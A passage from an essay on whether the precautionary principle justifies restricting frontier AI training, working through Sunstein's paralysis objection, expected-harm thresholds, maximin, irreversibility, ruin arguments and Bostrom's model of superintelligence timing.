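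The responses vary even more than the table suggests. Sunstein borrows a list from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest item only stops officials from treating uncertainty as a bar to regulation. Another adds a margin of safety, which for AI might mean capping model size well below the level at which anyone predicts danger. A stricter rule would make developers use the best available safeguards, and the strictest would prohibit the activity. Under Stewart's definitions, a developer could avoid the safeguards or the prohibition by showing "no appreciable risk". Sunstein adds that a principle could require only disclosure. A disclosure rule would give the developer a burden of production without shifting the burden of persuasion.

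### Every option carries a risk

Sunstein objected to a strong version of the precautionary principle that requires regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. To avoid absurdity, he assumed that the danger must have minimal scientific plausibility.

1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
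2. Allowing a new activity carries such a risk.
3. Restricting the activity carries such a risk too, because people lose its benefits, turn to substitutes with dangers of their own, or become poorer by paying for the restriction.
4. A partial restriction leaves some of each risk in place.
5. So the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, and gives no guidance.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the government was deciding whether to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would cause more than a hundred deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency pointed out that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with worse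 water.

The expense might also kill people. Some researchers believe that costly regulations cause deaths by making people poorer, although others dispute this. One estimate was a death for every $7.25 million spent, and another was one for every $15 million. On those figures, spending $200 million would cause about 28 or 13 deaths. Sunstein endorsed neither estimate. He needed only the possibility, because possible harms count under the strong principle. Both limits might kill people, so a rule against possible risks gives regulators no way to choose between them. They could choose by comparing the numbers. The stricter limit would be well worth having if it saved a hundred lives and caused 13 deaths, but not if it saved five and caused 28.

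*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), a shorter version of the argument, makes the same point about nuclear power. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid an accident will probably burn more coal, which contributes to global warming, so the precautionary principle seems both to require the ban and to forbid it.

Governments apply precaution selectively. Sunstein cited a comparison by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found that Europe had been more cautious about hormones in beef and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease. Sunstein thought this selectivity was unavoidable, since no society can be highly precautionary about every risk at once.

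### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein used five habits of thought to explain why so many people think the strong principle tells them what to do, even if it recommends nothing. These habits lead people to notice some risks and overlook others.

The most general bias is loss aversion. People mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so they give more weight to the harm a new technology might do than to the benefits they would miss without it. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. Most of the public believes that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than synthetic ones, an idea that 85% of toxicologists rejected in one survey.

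People also judge a risk by how easily examples of it come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Plane crashes therefore worry people more than heat waves do. When the possible outcome is frightening enough, people may give little weight to its probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. But they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

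The last habit is neglecting side effects. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had volunteers govern a simulated region whose people faced hunger, disease and water shortages. Many volunteers, including highly educated ones, caused disasters because they dealt with one problem at a time. For example, they added cattle without foreseeing that the herds would overgraze the land.

These findings explain how someone could mistake an empty principle for a useful one, but they do not show that any particular fear is exaggerated. Some of the same habits lead people to take too few precautions. Sunstein reports, for example, that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the availability heuristic could make people underestimate the danger of one, although films and novels may have the opposite effect.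 Sunstein also grants that people tend to be unrealistically optimistic, that officials can neglect long-term risks, and that a precautionary principle may do some practical good by drawing attention to neglected dangers.

### Thresholds and worst cases

An obvious reply to Sunstein is that almost nobody holds the principle he attacked. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the economist Alan Randall points out that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The reply holds for the Rio Declaration, but less well for the Wingspread Statement, and not at all for a legislator who demands proof that no damage will occur.

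A defender of the precautionary principle could change any part of Manson's three-part structure by requiring stronger evidence, limiting the principle to worse harms, or choosing a milder remedy. Manson showed what goes wrong if the level of evidence is too low. He considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The standard objection to Pascal is that a different God might punish people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. A frontier model could conceivably destroy humanity, but it is also conceivable that only a frontier model could save humanity from a future plague. If conceivability is enough, the catastrophe principle both forbids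 and requires training the model.

Requiring better evidence helps only if the evidence for the two dangers differs. Steel makes this point in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) against philosophers who think a minimum level of evidence solves the problem. If the evidence for a precaution's side effects also reaches the minimum, the contradiction returns. Turner and Hartzell add that a very high minimum would stop the principle from applying to the cases of uncertainty it was meant for.

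The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It uses the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious for general use. Suppose one option is worth 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option, even if good conditions are 99% certain. Gardiner therefore restricted the rule to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of them adapted from Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out:

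- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic threats.

This avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, because the cautious option has to guarantee an acceptable result. But Steel thinks the conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution has few drawbacks and reliably prevents a catastrophe, nearly every theory recommends it, so the principle doesn't help with hard cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases.

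When Gardiner's principle is applied to frontier training, the dispute is mostly about his second condition, that the potential gains matter little compared with avoiding disaster. Someone who thinks advanced AI would bring modest conveniences could say that this condition is met. Someone who expects it to cure major diseases would say that the gains matter enormously, and might add that a world without those cures is itself unacceptable. Gardiner likewise thought the real disagreement about climate change was over whether the conditions were met.

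Minimax regret can also claim to be a cautious rule. Under it, people choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the chemical would harm animals that drink from it. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. If people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, the total is −17. If they leave the lake alone, the worst result is −12, so under maximin they should leave it alone. But if the chemical would have worked, leaving the lake alone produces −12 when −5 was possible, a regret of 7. Adding the chemical produces a regret of at most 5, when it fails to save the lake, so under minimax regret they should add it. Supporters and opponents of a pause in AI training could likewise each claim to be following the cautious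 rule.

### Steel's consistency test

Steel accepted that Sunstein had found a real contradiction, and looked for a way to prevent it. His version of the precautionary principle begins with the weak principle that uncertainty is no reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. He did not think this was trivial, because it rules out any decision method that stalls whenever the science is uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis could be such a method, since it needs probabilities that may be unknown.

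Steel then required any precaution to be proportionate to the threat, and he defined proportionality by two tests. The first is consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. The second is efficiency: people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. To apply these tests, a regulator first decides what harm to prevent, then uses the lowest level of evidence at which the principle does not also rule out the remedy.

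Suppose a government has a rule to stop any activity if there is scientific evidence that it could kill a million people. Tests suggest that a model in training could help a novice spread a deadly virus, so under the rule the government should stop the training run. Other scientists then produce evidence that stopping the run could also kill a million people by delaying a vaccine. The rule now also counts against stopping the run, so it fails the consistency test. The government could require stronger evidence, until only one of the two dangers qualifies, or it could choose a different remedy, such as letting the run continue but keeping the finished model from the public. If tighter security would prevent the harm as well as a halt would, the government should choose tighter security under the efficiency test.

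This is the best of the replies, because it lets a regulator notice when a precaution is self-defeating. It still requires judgement about what counts as the same harm. A million deaths from one epidemic might or might not be the same harm as a million deaths spread over thirty years of slower medical progress, and the answer could determine whether the halt passes. Sunstein predicted that any amended principle would come to resemble an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Steel's does, though it can work without numerical probabilities.

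### A rule for one class of acts

A law that forbids anyone to train a frontier model without approval is much narrower than the principle Sunstein attacked. It covers one kind of act, and if the evidence does not settle whether that act is safe, the developer may not go ahead. Officials and developers can both follow it. The law doesn't apply to other laws or to delays, so it cannot forbid itself. The first step of Sunstein's argument is false of such a rule, so the charge of paralysis fails.

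But a coherent law can still be unjustified. A law requiring approval for knitting would also give clear guidance. Sunstein's objection applies again when the legislature has to explain why it chose this class of acts. If its only argument is that training might cause a catastrophe, an opponent can reply that delay also carries possible risks. The legislature then needs a reason to think one set of risks is worse or better supported than the other, and the strong principle cannot supply one. This agrees with the liberal view that a state must justify a licensing law before anyone has to prove anything under it.

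The philosopher Per Sandin tried to avoid the comparison by arguing that each precaution belongs to a context. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics, the aim is to prevent infection in the patient, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel replied that nobody has explained why a decision about prescribing should ignore a plausible and serious side effect. The same reply applies to a licensing agency that treats the losses caused by delay as outside its responsibility.

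The surviving part of Sunstein's objection is the worry that a rule of prior approval will ignore the harm that restriction can cause. The threshold for restriction, *R* / (*R* + *W*), depends on both the harm from a wrongful restriction, *R*, and the harm from a wrongful permission, *W*. An agency told only to ask whether a model is dangerous in effect sets *R* to zero. The threshold then also falls to zero, so any chance of harm is a reason to refuse approval.

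For a frontier model, *R* could include each kind of drawback on Sunstein's list. Patients might wait longer for a treatment that the model would have helped to find. A less careful developer, perhaps in a country without the rule, might train a similar model first. The tests and the waiting would also cost money. These drawbacks may be small compared with the danger, but somebody has to estimate them. A legislature could do so when it decides which models need approval, or it could instruct the agency to consider them in each case. Requiring a model to be "acceptably safe" also lets the agency weigh these drawbacks, while requiring "no appreciable risk" does not.

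Putting the burden of proof on the developer has an advantage that Sunstein's argument does not undermine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri notes that a company has a reason to investigate risks if it must show safety, but may prefer not to know about them if it can proceed until someone proves harm. She suggests sharing the burden. Those who want to regulate an activity would first provide some evidence that it could do serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would then have to supply information to get it approved.

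Sunstein likewise wanted the response to grow with the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A legislature that followed this advice could begin by requiring frontier developers to test their models and report the results, and require approval only if the results were alarming. But a single training run might cause a catastrophe before the legislature reached the later steps. Sunstein thought low-probability catastrophes deserved careful attention, and he later made room for special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm.

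### The innovation principle

Both sides of the AI debate have appealed to principles of this kind. According to Kaivanto, several publications between 2018 and 2020 called for immediate precautions against AI, including a report on malicious uses of the technology and a brief from the European Trade Union Institute. In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, replied with a list of ten ways the precautionary principle undermines progress in AI. It urged policymakers to adopt an "innovation principle" instead. Like Thierer, whose work it drew on, the foundation wanted people to be free to innovate by default.

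The innovation principle came from European industry. Starting in 2013, a group of companies called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum asked the European Union to ensure that whenever it considers a new rule, "the impact on innovation should be fully assessed and addressed". Critics saw this as a way for lobbyists to neutralize the precautionary principle. The European Commission announced in 2018 that it would apply the innovation principle to any new rules on AI, and Kaivanto reports that it guided the development of the EU's AI Act.

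Kaivanto argues that the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible in their weak forms. Under the weak precautionary principle, a government should consider the harm from wrongly permitting an activity even before the science is certain. Under the weak innovation principle, it should consider the harm from wrongly restricting an activity, and a sensible government would do both. The strong forms conflict because each treats one harm as something that no amount of the other could outweigh.

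To show how the weak forms fit together, Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to decide from imperfect tests. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it, and let *L* be how many times more likely the test results are if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. Restriction does less expected harm when

*L* > ((1 − *p*) × *R*) / (*p* × *W*).

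Suppose *p* is one in ten. If a wrongful permission is nine times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the right-hand side equals 1, so the government should restrict the model if the results are even slightly more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a safe one. If a wrongful permission is 900 times as bad, the right-hand side falls to 0.01, and the government should restrict the model unless the results are at least 100 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If no existing test is that informative, the results cannot change the decision, and the government should restrict the model at once. Kaivanto identifies this case with weak precaution. In the opposite case, where the right-hand side is so high that no test could justify restriction, the innovation principle applies and the activity should go ahead. Between these extremes, the results can change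 the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

The size of the middle range depends on how well the tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If the tests are worthless, *L* is always 1 and the middle range disappears. People who think the expected harm of permission is a little greater will want to stop AI development, and people who think it is a little smaller will want no restrictions. Kaivanto suggests that this is how opinion polarizes when the public stops trusting the science. Both sides have a reason to want better tests of frontier models, since good tests could narrow their disagreement without changing anyone's values.

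Kaivanto is cautious about applying the method to frontier models. The method requires estimates of *R* and *W* for a specific restriction, and a general-purpose model has more possible uses and misuses than anyone can list. Opposing groups would also dispute whatever figures a government chose. The two weak principles are compatible partly because neither assigns the burden of proof, so a government that adopted both would still need a rule for the many cases where people cannot agree on the figures.

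## Whether unequal stakes shift the burden

People who cannot agree on figures may still agree that one mistake would be far worse than the other. Wrongly restricting a model might deprive the public of a better one for a year, while wrongly permitting it might kill millions. Many advocates of precaution argue that such unequal stakes put the burden of proof on the developer. Critics reply that the same reasoning would justify stopping almost anything, or that stopping AI could be the greater disaster.

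### How small a risk is enough

The threshold *R* / (*R* + *W*) assumes that stopping a dangerous run prevents all the harm it would have done. In practice a restriction may prevent only part of it. Let *p* now be the probability that a run is catastrophic, *H* the harm that stopping it would avoid if it is, and *B* the benefit that people would lose if it is not. By the same reasoning as before, restriction is worth it when

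*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model would make medical discoveries that save 10,000 lives if it is safe, and would kill ten million people if it is not. *H* is then 1,000 times *B*, and the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose other developers keep training similar models, so stopping this one removes only a tenth of the danger. *H* then falls to 100 times *B*, and the threshold rises to 1/101, or about 1%.

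The restriction might also cause a catastrophe, for example by giving a government powers that it uses to entrench itself. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of this, and that it would be as bad as the catastrophe the government feared, a loss of 1,000*B*. This adds an expected loss of *B*. Restriction is then worth it only when 100*pB* > (1 − *p*)*B* + *B*, which means *p* must exceed 2/101, or about 2%.

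| Illustration | Harm avoided if the run is catastrophic | Added expected cost of restricting | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the run removes all the danger | 1,000*B* | None | About 0.1% |
| Others continue, so it removes a tenth | 100*B* | None | About 1% |
| Others continue, and restriction has a 0.1% chance of causing an equal catastrophe | 100*B* | *B* | About 2% |

The threshold has risen twentyfold to 2%, although the assumed severity of a catastrophe has not changed. That is still far below the 50% that an ordinary civil court requires. A government that was 95% sure a run was harmless would have reason to stop it in all three cases.

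### Catastrophes on both sides

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, objects that policy choices often carry catastrophic risks whichever option is chosen. Research on new viruses might prevent the next pandemic or cause it. Missile defence might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one. AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. If either option could end in disaster, the size of the disaster seems to give no reason to prefer one over the other.

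The third illustration already includes one such opposite catastrophe, and its arithmetic works for any figures. Let *W* again be the full harm of a catastrophe, *e* the share of the danger that the restriction removes, and *q* the chance that the restriction causes an equal catastrophe. The threshold becomes

(*B* + *qW*) / (*B* + *eW*).

With *q* at 0.1% and *e* at a tenth, the threshold is about 2% if the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefit, and about 1% if it is a million times as bad. It never drops below *q* / *e*, here 1%. So once a restriction has a catastrophic risk of its own, assuming an even worse AI disaster soon makes little difference. The likelihood of each disaster and the share of the danger the restriction removes matter much more. If stopping one developer removed only a hundredth of the danger, the threshold in the third illustration would rise from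 2% to 18%.

The objection, like Manson's comparison with Pascal's wager, therefore works against anyone who argues from the mere possibility of catastrophe. Someone with evidence that the run is more dangerous than the restriction can answer it. The objection also gives advocates of restriction a reason to care about how a rule is designed, because a rule that covers every developer and limits what officials can do with their powers has a higher *e* and a lower *q*.

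### When nobody knows the probability

All of this requires some value for *p*. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that the prospect of a European war was uncertain in this way, since there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The war began two years later, so an event whose probability nobody can calculate is not necessarily unlikely.

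Phillips-Robins thinks Knight's distinction is of no use to policymakers, and cites Milton Friedman's view that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything. Whether someone eats at a restaurant or stays home during a Covid-19 outbreak, the choice implies a view of the danger. Likewise, an official who does nothing about AI in effect assumes that the danger is small. Sunstein replies that dogs also behave around traffic as if they had estimated probabilities, but this does not mean that they know the odds. Both points seem right, because whatever officials do implies a probability, but that probability is not evidence of how likely the harm is.

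Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that people can roughly estimate the risk that AI causes extinction by multiplying the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that the conflict ends in extinction. Tokson thinks each part has precedents, such as AI systems that already outperform people at narrow tasks, systems that have pursued the wrong goal, and species that died out after a more capable one arrived.

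This is better than refusing to estimate, but the errors multiply too. Suppose someone estimates the three parts at 30%, 20% and 15%, which multiply to 0.9%. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from 0.03% to 24%. That range extends below the lowest threshold in the table and far above the highest.

Tokson also cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or something equally bad. In the best-known survey of that period, by the research group AI Impacts, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded. A 10% chance is well above all three thresholds, but the experts were estimating the danger from all future AI, and one training run in 2026 would account for only part of it.

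A range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. Sunstein imagines a regulation that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. Similarly, if everyone agreed that *p* was between 3% and 20%, a government could stop the run under any of the three illustrations. It needs another method when the range crosses the threshold.

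### Avoiding the worst case

Tokson uses maximin, the rule that Gardiner built into his precautionary principle. Tokson argues that if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and nobody can quantify the costs and benefits, regulating is better than waiting until somebody can.

Phillips-Robins objects that under maximin a regulator would have to reject a life-saving heart drug because of a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious problem. But that regulator knows the probability, so the case doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions for using maximin. Sunstein makes a similar reply to economists who say that only an infinitely cautious person would follow maximin.

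A harder objection to answer, also from Phillips-Robins, is that no policy can rule out a terrible pandemic. The worst case is therefore the same under every policy, and a regulator cannot use maximin to choose among them. The same problem arises when a country considers halting its own frontier training. As long as someone abroad could train a catastrophic model, the worst case is equally bad with or without the halt. Tokson avoids this problem by asking whether regulation reduces the risk, but answering that requires judging probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

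Sunstein builds on Gardiner's conditions but compares the options with each other. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks maximin makes most sense if one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not require large sacrifices. He compares an option worth 10 at best and −5 at worst with one worth 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first, which is sensible if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if people would barely notice it and care a lot about the step from 10 to 15. So even without probabilities, someone has to judge how much worse one outcome is than another. Sunstein also imagines a society facing a thousand hazards, each of which might be catastrophic. If it spent all its money on eliminating the first few, it would have nothing left for ordinary dangers that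 were 90% likely to happen.

These conditions favour precautions that sacrifice less. Guarding a model's weights against theft, for example, costs little compared with the value of the model. A long halt would sacrifice much more, because Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a real prospect, its probability is unknown, and it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

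### Losses nobody can undo

After attacking the strong precautionary principle, Sunstein proposed two narrower principles. The first concerns catastrophic harm. Its mildest form only tells officials to count an unlikely catastrophe at its full expected harm. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, so even this form would change some decisions. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. A government that doubled *H* for this reason would roughly halve the threshold.

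Sunstein's other principle, which concerns irreversible harm, is that officials should pay something extra to keep their options open if they might learn more later. It draws on a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or log it. Logging is irreversible, but a society that preserves the forest can still log it next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that someone who compares the expected benefits of logging now with those of never logging will therefore log too readily.

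Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose, again for illustration, that release would bring a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 60 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average, so it looks better than never releasing. Suppose also that a year of tests would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 5.1 more than releasing now, because the developer would release the model only if it turned out to be safe.

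If the tests would reveal nothing, however, waiting a year and then releasing is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 60 = 2.1, which is less than the value of releasing at once. Delay has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. A government that relies on this argument should make sure someone collects evidence during the delay.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. Patients can die waiting for a cure, and a careful developer that stops may never regain its lead over a careless one. Sunstein acknowledges that almost any decision is irreversible in some respect. Applying his principle therefore requires a judgement about which permanent losses are serious. The principle is more helpful when one choice leaves the other open, as pausing a training run and keeping the half-trained model usually does.

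### Repeated risks of ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, and four co-authors defended a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They separated harms that stay local from harms that can spread through a whole system and destroy it, which they called ruin. A gambler can keep playing after a small loss but not after losing everything. When an action could bring ruin on a global scale, they required near-certainty that it was safe and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposed it.

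Their main reason is that small risks add up. If each training run has a 0.1% chance of ending in ruin, a hundred runs have a combined chance of about 10%, and a thousand runs about 63%. A government that checks each run separately against a threshold of 1% would approve all of them. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has good reason to consider all the runs a policy allows together.

But the total holds only if each new run is as dangerous as the last. If the first run had a 0.1% chance of ruin and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the combined chance would never exceed 0.2%. Safety research could make the risk fall in this way, while growing capabilities could make it rise. Refusing to act can also leave repeated risks in place, since engineered pandemics and nuclear war threaten the world every year and advanced AI might help prevent them.

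Taleb and his co-authors applied their rule to genetically modified crops, which they thought could do systemic damage, but not to nuclear power, because they expected the damage from a reactor accident to stay local. Sunstein says that both examples, which other writers had used to defend maximin, now look badly out of date. This suggests that people can easily put the wrong technology in the dangerous class, though it does not refute the argument about ruin. The legislature still has to provide evidence that frontier training belongs in that class.

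### Tiny chances of vast harm

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) offers the rule of thumb that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He wrote the essay after the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the editors would have needed extraordinary confidence to dismiss that possibility, and that they could not have had the expertise to justify that confidence. He does not claim that doomsday is likely.

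Price counts about one serious accident in ten million commercial flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that could threaten the species. By the threshold, this limit is right if *H* is ten million times *B*, for example if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth and stopping the run would lead to 800 deaths. The limit is much too low if the benefits at stake are larger.

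Price's rule supports a duty to investigate at a much lower probability of catastrophe than it does a prohibition. Suppose that safety tests sacrifice 1% of the benefit that a ban would, and that they catch half of all catastrophic models in time. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefit, tests are justified when *p* is above about 0.002%, a fiftieth of the threshold for a ban.

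Phillips-Robins warns that such reasoning can let a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh everything else, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. The legal scholar Richard Posner gave the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a tiny chance of collapsing the Earth into a dense sphere. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600 million, and other writers use far larger figures. Anyone could then stop a project just by suggesting that it might end the world.

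This conclusion is surprisingly hard to reject outright. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million people to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a very slightly lower chance of saving ten times as many. After enough such steps, each of which looks like an improvement, the chance of success is close to zero and the number of people who could be saved is enormous. Someone who rejects the final gamble has to reject one of the steps.

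Phillips-Robins replies on practical grounds that the evidence for an extravagant claim is usually weak, so people should give more weight to what they already know about claims of that type. If a forecast harm becomes ten times bigger but twenty times less believable, the expected harm halves. Phillips-Robins therefore wants regulators who rely on tiny probabilities to give a plausible account in words as well.

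The same article gives a reason not to overcorrect. Some quantities reach extreme values far more often than their typical values suggest. The largest monthly rise in American share prices between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, but a bell curve fitted to the same data would predict a maximum of about 16%. Death tolls from wars and pandemics follow a similar pattern. A long run of minor AI incidents would therefore be weak evidence of how bad the worst one could be.

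The charge of fanaticism is a serious objection to a threshold of one in ten million, where nobody could tell a real danger from an error in the estimate. It has much less force at 1% or 2%, because people aren't considered fanatical for insuring their homes against fires that are less likely than that.

### The cost of delay

The unequal stakes might also favour faster development. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for ageing and most illnesses, so not developing it is also risky.

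Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If it is never launched, people alive today would live another 40 years on average. A successful launch would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds and raise that average to 1,400 years, while a failed launch would kill everyone at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit is 33%.

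This is the same threshold formula with different stakes. If the launch would have gone well, each person loses 1,360 years by never launching (*B*). If it would have gone badly, never launching saves each person 40 years (*H*). The threshold, *B* / (*B* + *H*), is therefore 1,360/1,400, or 97%. It is so high because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and compares launching with never launching.

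A government is more likely to consider a delay. In a second model the chance of disaster falls each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists how long to wait:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
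| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when the risk is high and research lowers it slowly. If research doesn't lower the risk, there is nothing to wait for, and if research lowers it very fast, the wait is short.

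Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, and the initial risk is 50%, the advice changes from launching now to never launching when there is no safety progress. With safety progress of 1% a year, it changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. Making life after the launch twice as good shifts the advice back towards launching sooner. A version that includes all of this, and also assumes that people value extra years less the more they already have, still recommends some very large gambles. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has dropped to about 21%.

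Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing before wide release. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is about nine months. Adding safety tests to his model delays the launch in some scenarios and brings it forward in others, where good results can justify going ahead sooner. Bostrom points out that tests are valuable only if the people in charge will act on the results.

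The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It takes the average of 40 remaining years and assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population, because most people are young enough to survive the next decade. In the table's case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the same formula with realistic death rates gives a wait of roughly ten years instead of eight months. Bostrom is still right that delay leads to deaths, but his short waits depend heavily on this simplification.

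Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes the decision to count only existing people. Someone who cares about future generations would include them in *H*, since extinction would prevent them from living, and that could make the harm enormously larger. Bostrom says he has left this perspective for later work, and in 2003 he had argued that very long delays could be worth it if they made extinction less likely. Binder's earlier timing model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), took the wider view and gave a much lower figure. Binder was surprised to find that even risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

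Haggstrom also complains that the paper does not mention consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, even though only the patient dies if the operation fails. A developer that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's life. Haggstrom concedes that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but wants the consent of at least a solid majority. Bostrom's own analysis gives this complaint some support, because he finds that old and sick people should usually prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people. No single date is best for all of them, so a calculation of average life expectancy cannot replace their agreement.

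Bostrom does not claim that his models support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Governments might impose oppressive controls to enforce the pause, or never lift it. In the threshold calculation, most of these risks either lower *e*, the share of the danger that a restriction removes, or raise *q*, the chance that the restriction causes a disaster of its own. They are reasons to demand stronger evidence before a halt and to prefer restrictions that other countries will join.

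Stopping one training run is also a much smaller step than giving up superintelligence. Suppose halting a run would delay the end of all disease and ageing by a month. The delay would lead to about five million deaths, a terrible loss. But if the month were enough to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, the threshold for halting the run would be only about 0.06%. Hardly anyone expects halting one run to delay cures that much, or a month to be enough to prevent such a catastrophe, but the example shows that the threshold for a short pause can be low even for someone very optimistic about AI.

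### Who has to bring the evidence

Price argues that when one error is much worse than the other, the side that risks the worse error should bear the heavier burden of proof. His example is the criminal trial, where the prosecution has the heavier burden because it is so bad to convict an innocent person. He concludes that people who want to set aside concerns about an AI catastrophe face an exceedingly high bar.

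But a criminal trial combines two rules, one about who must prove the case and one about how strong the proof must be. The harm of a wrongful conviction explains why the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It cannot fully explain why the prosecution has the burden, because a person who sues over an unpaid debt has the burden too, and in that case a mistake in either direction is about equally bad. Price's other example, taken from the philosopher Heather Douglas, separates the rules more clearly. Emergency doctors treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have had, because missing a real one is much worse. The threshold for treatment is low, but the hospital still runs the tests, and no one expects patients to prove that they are ill.

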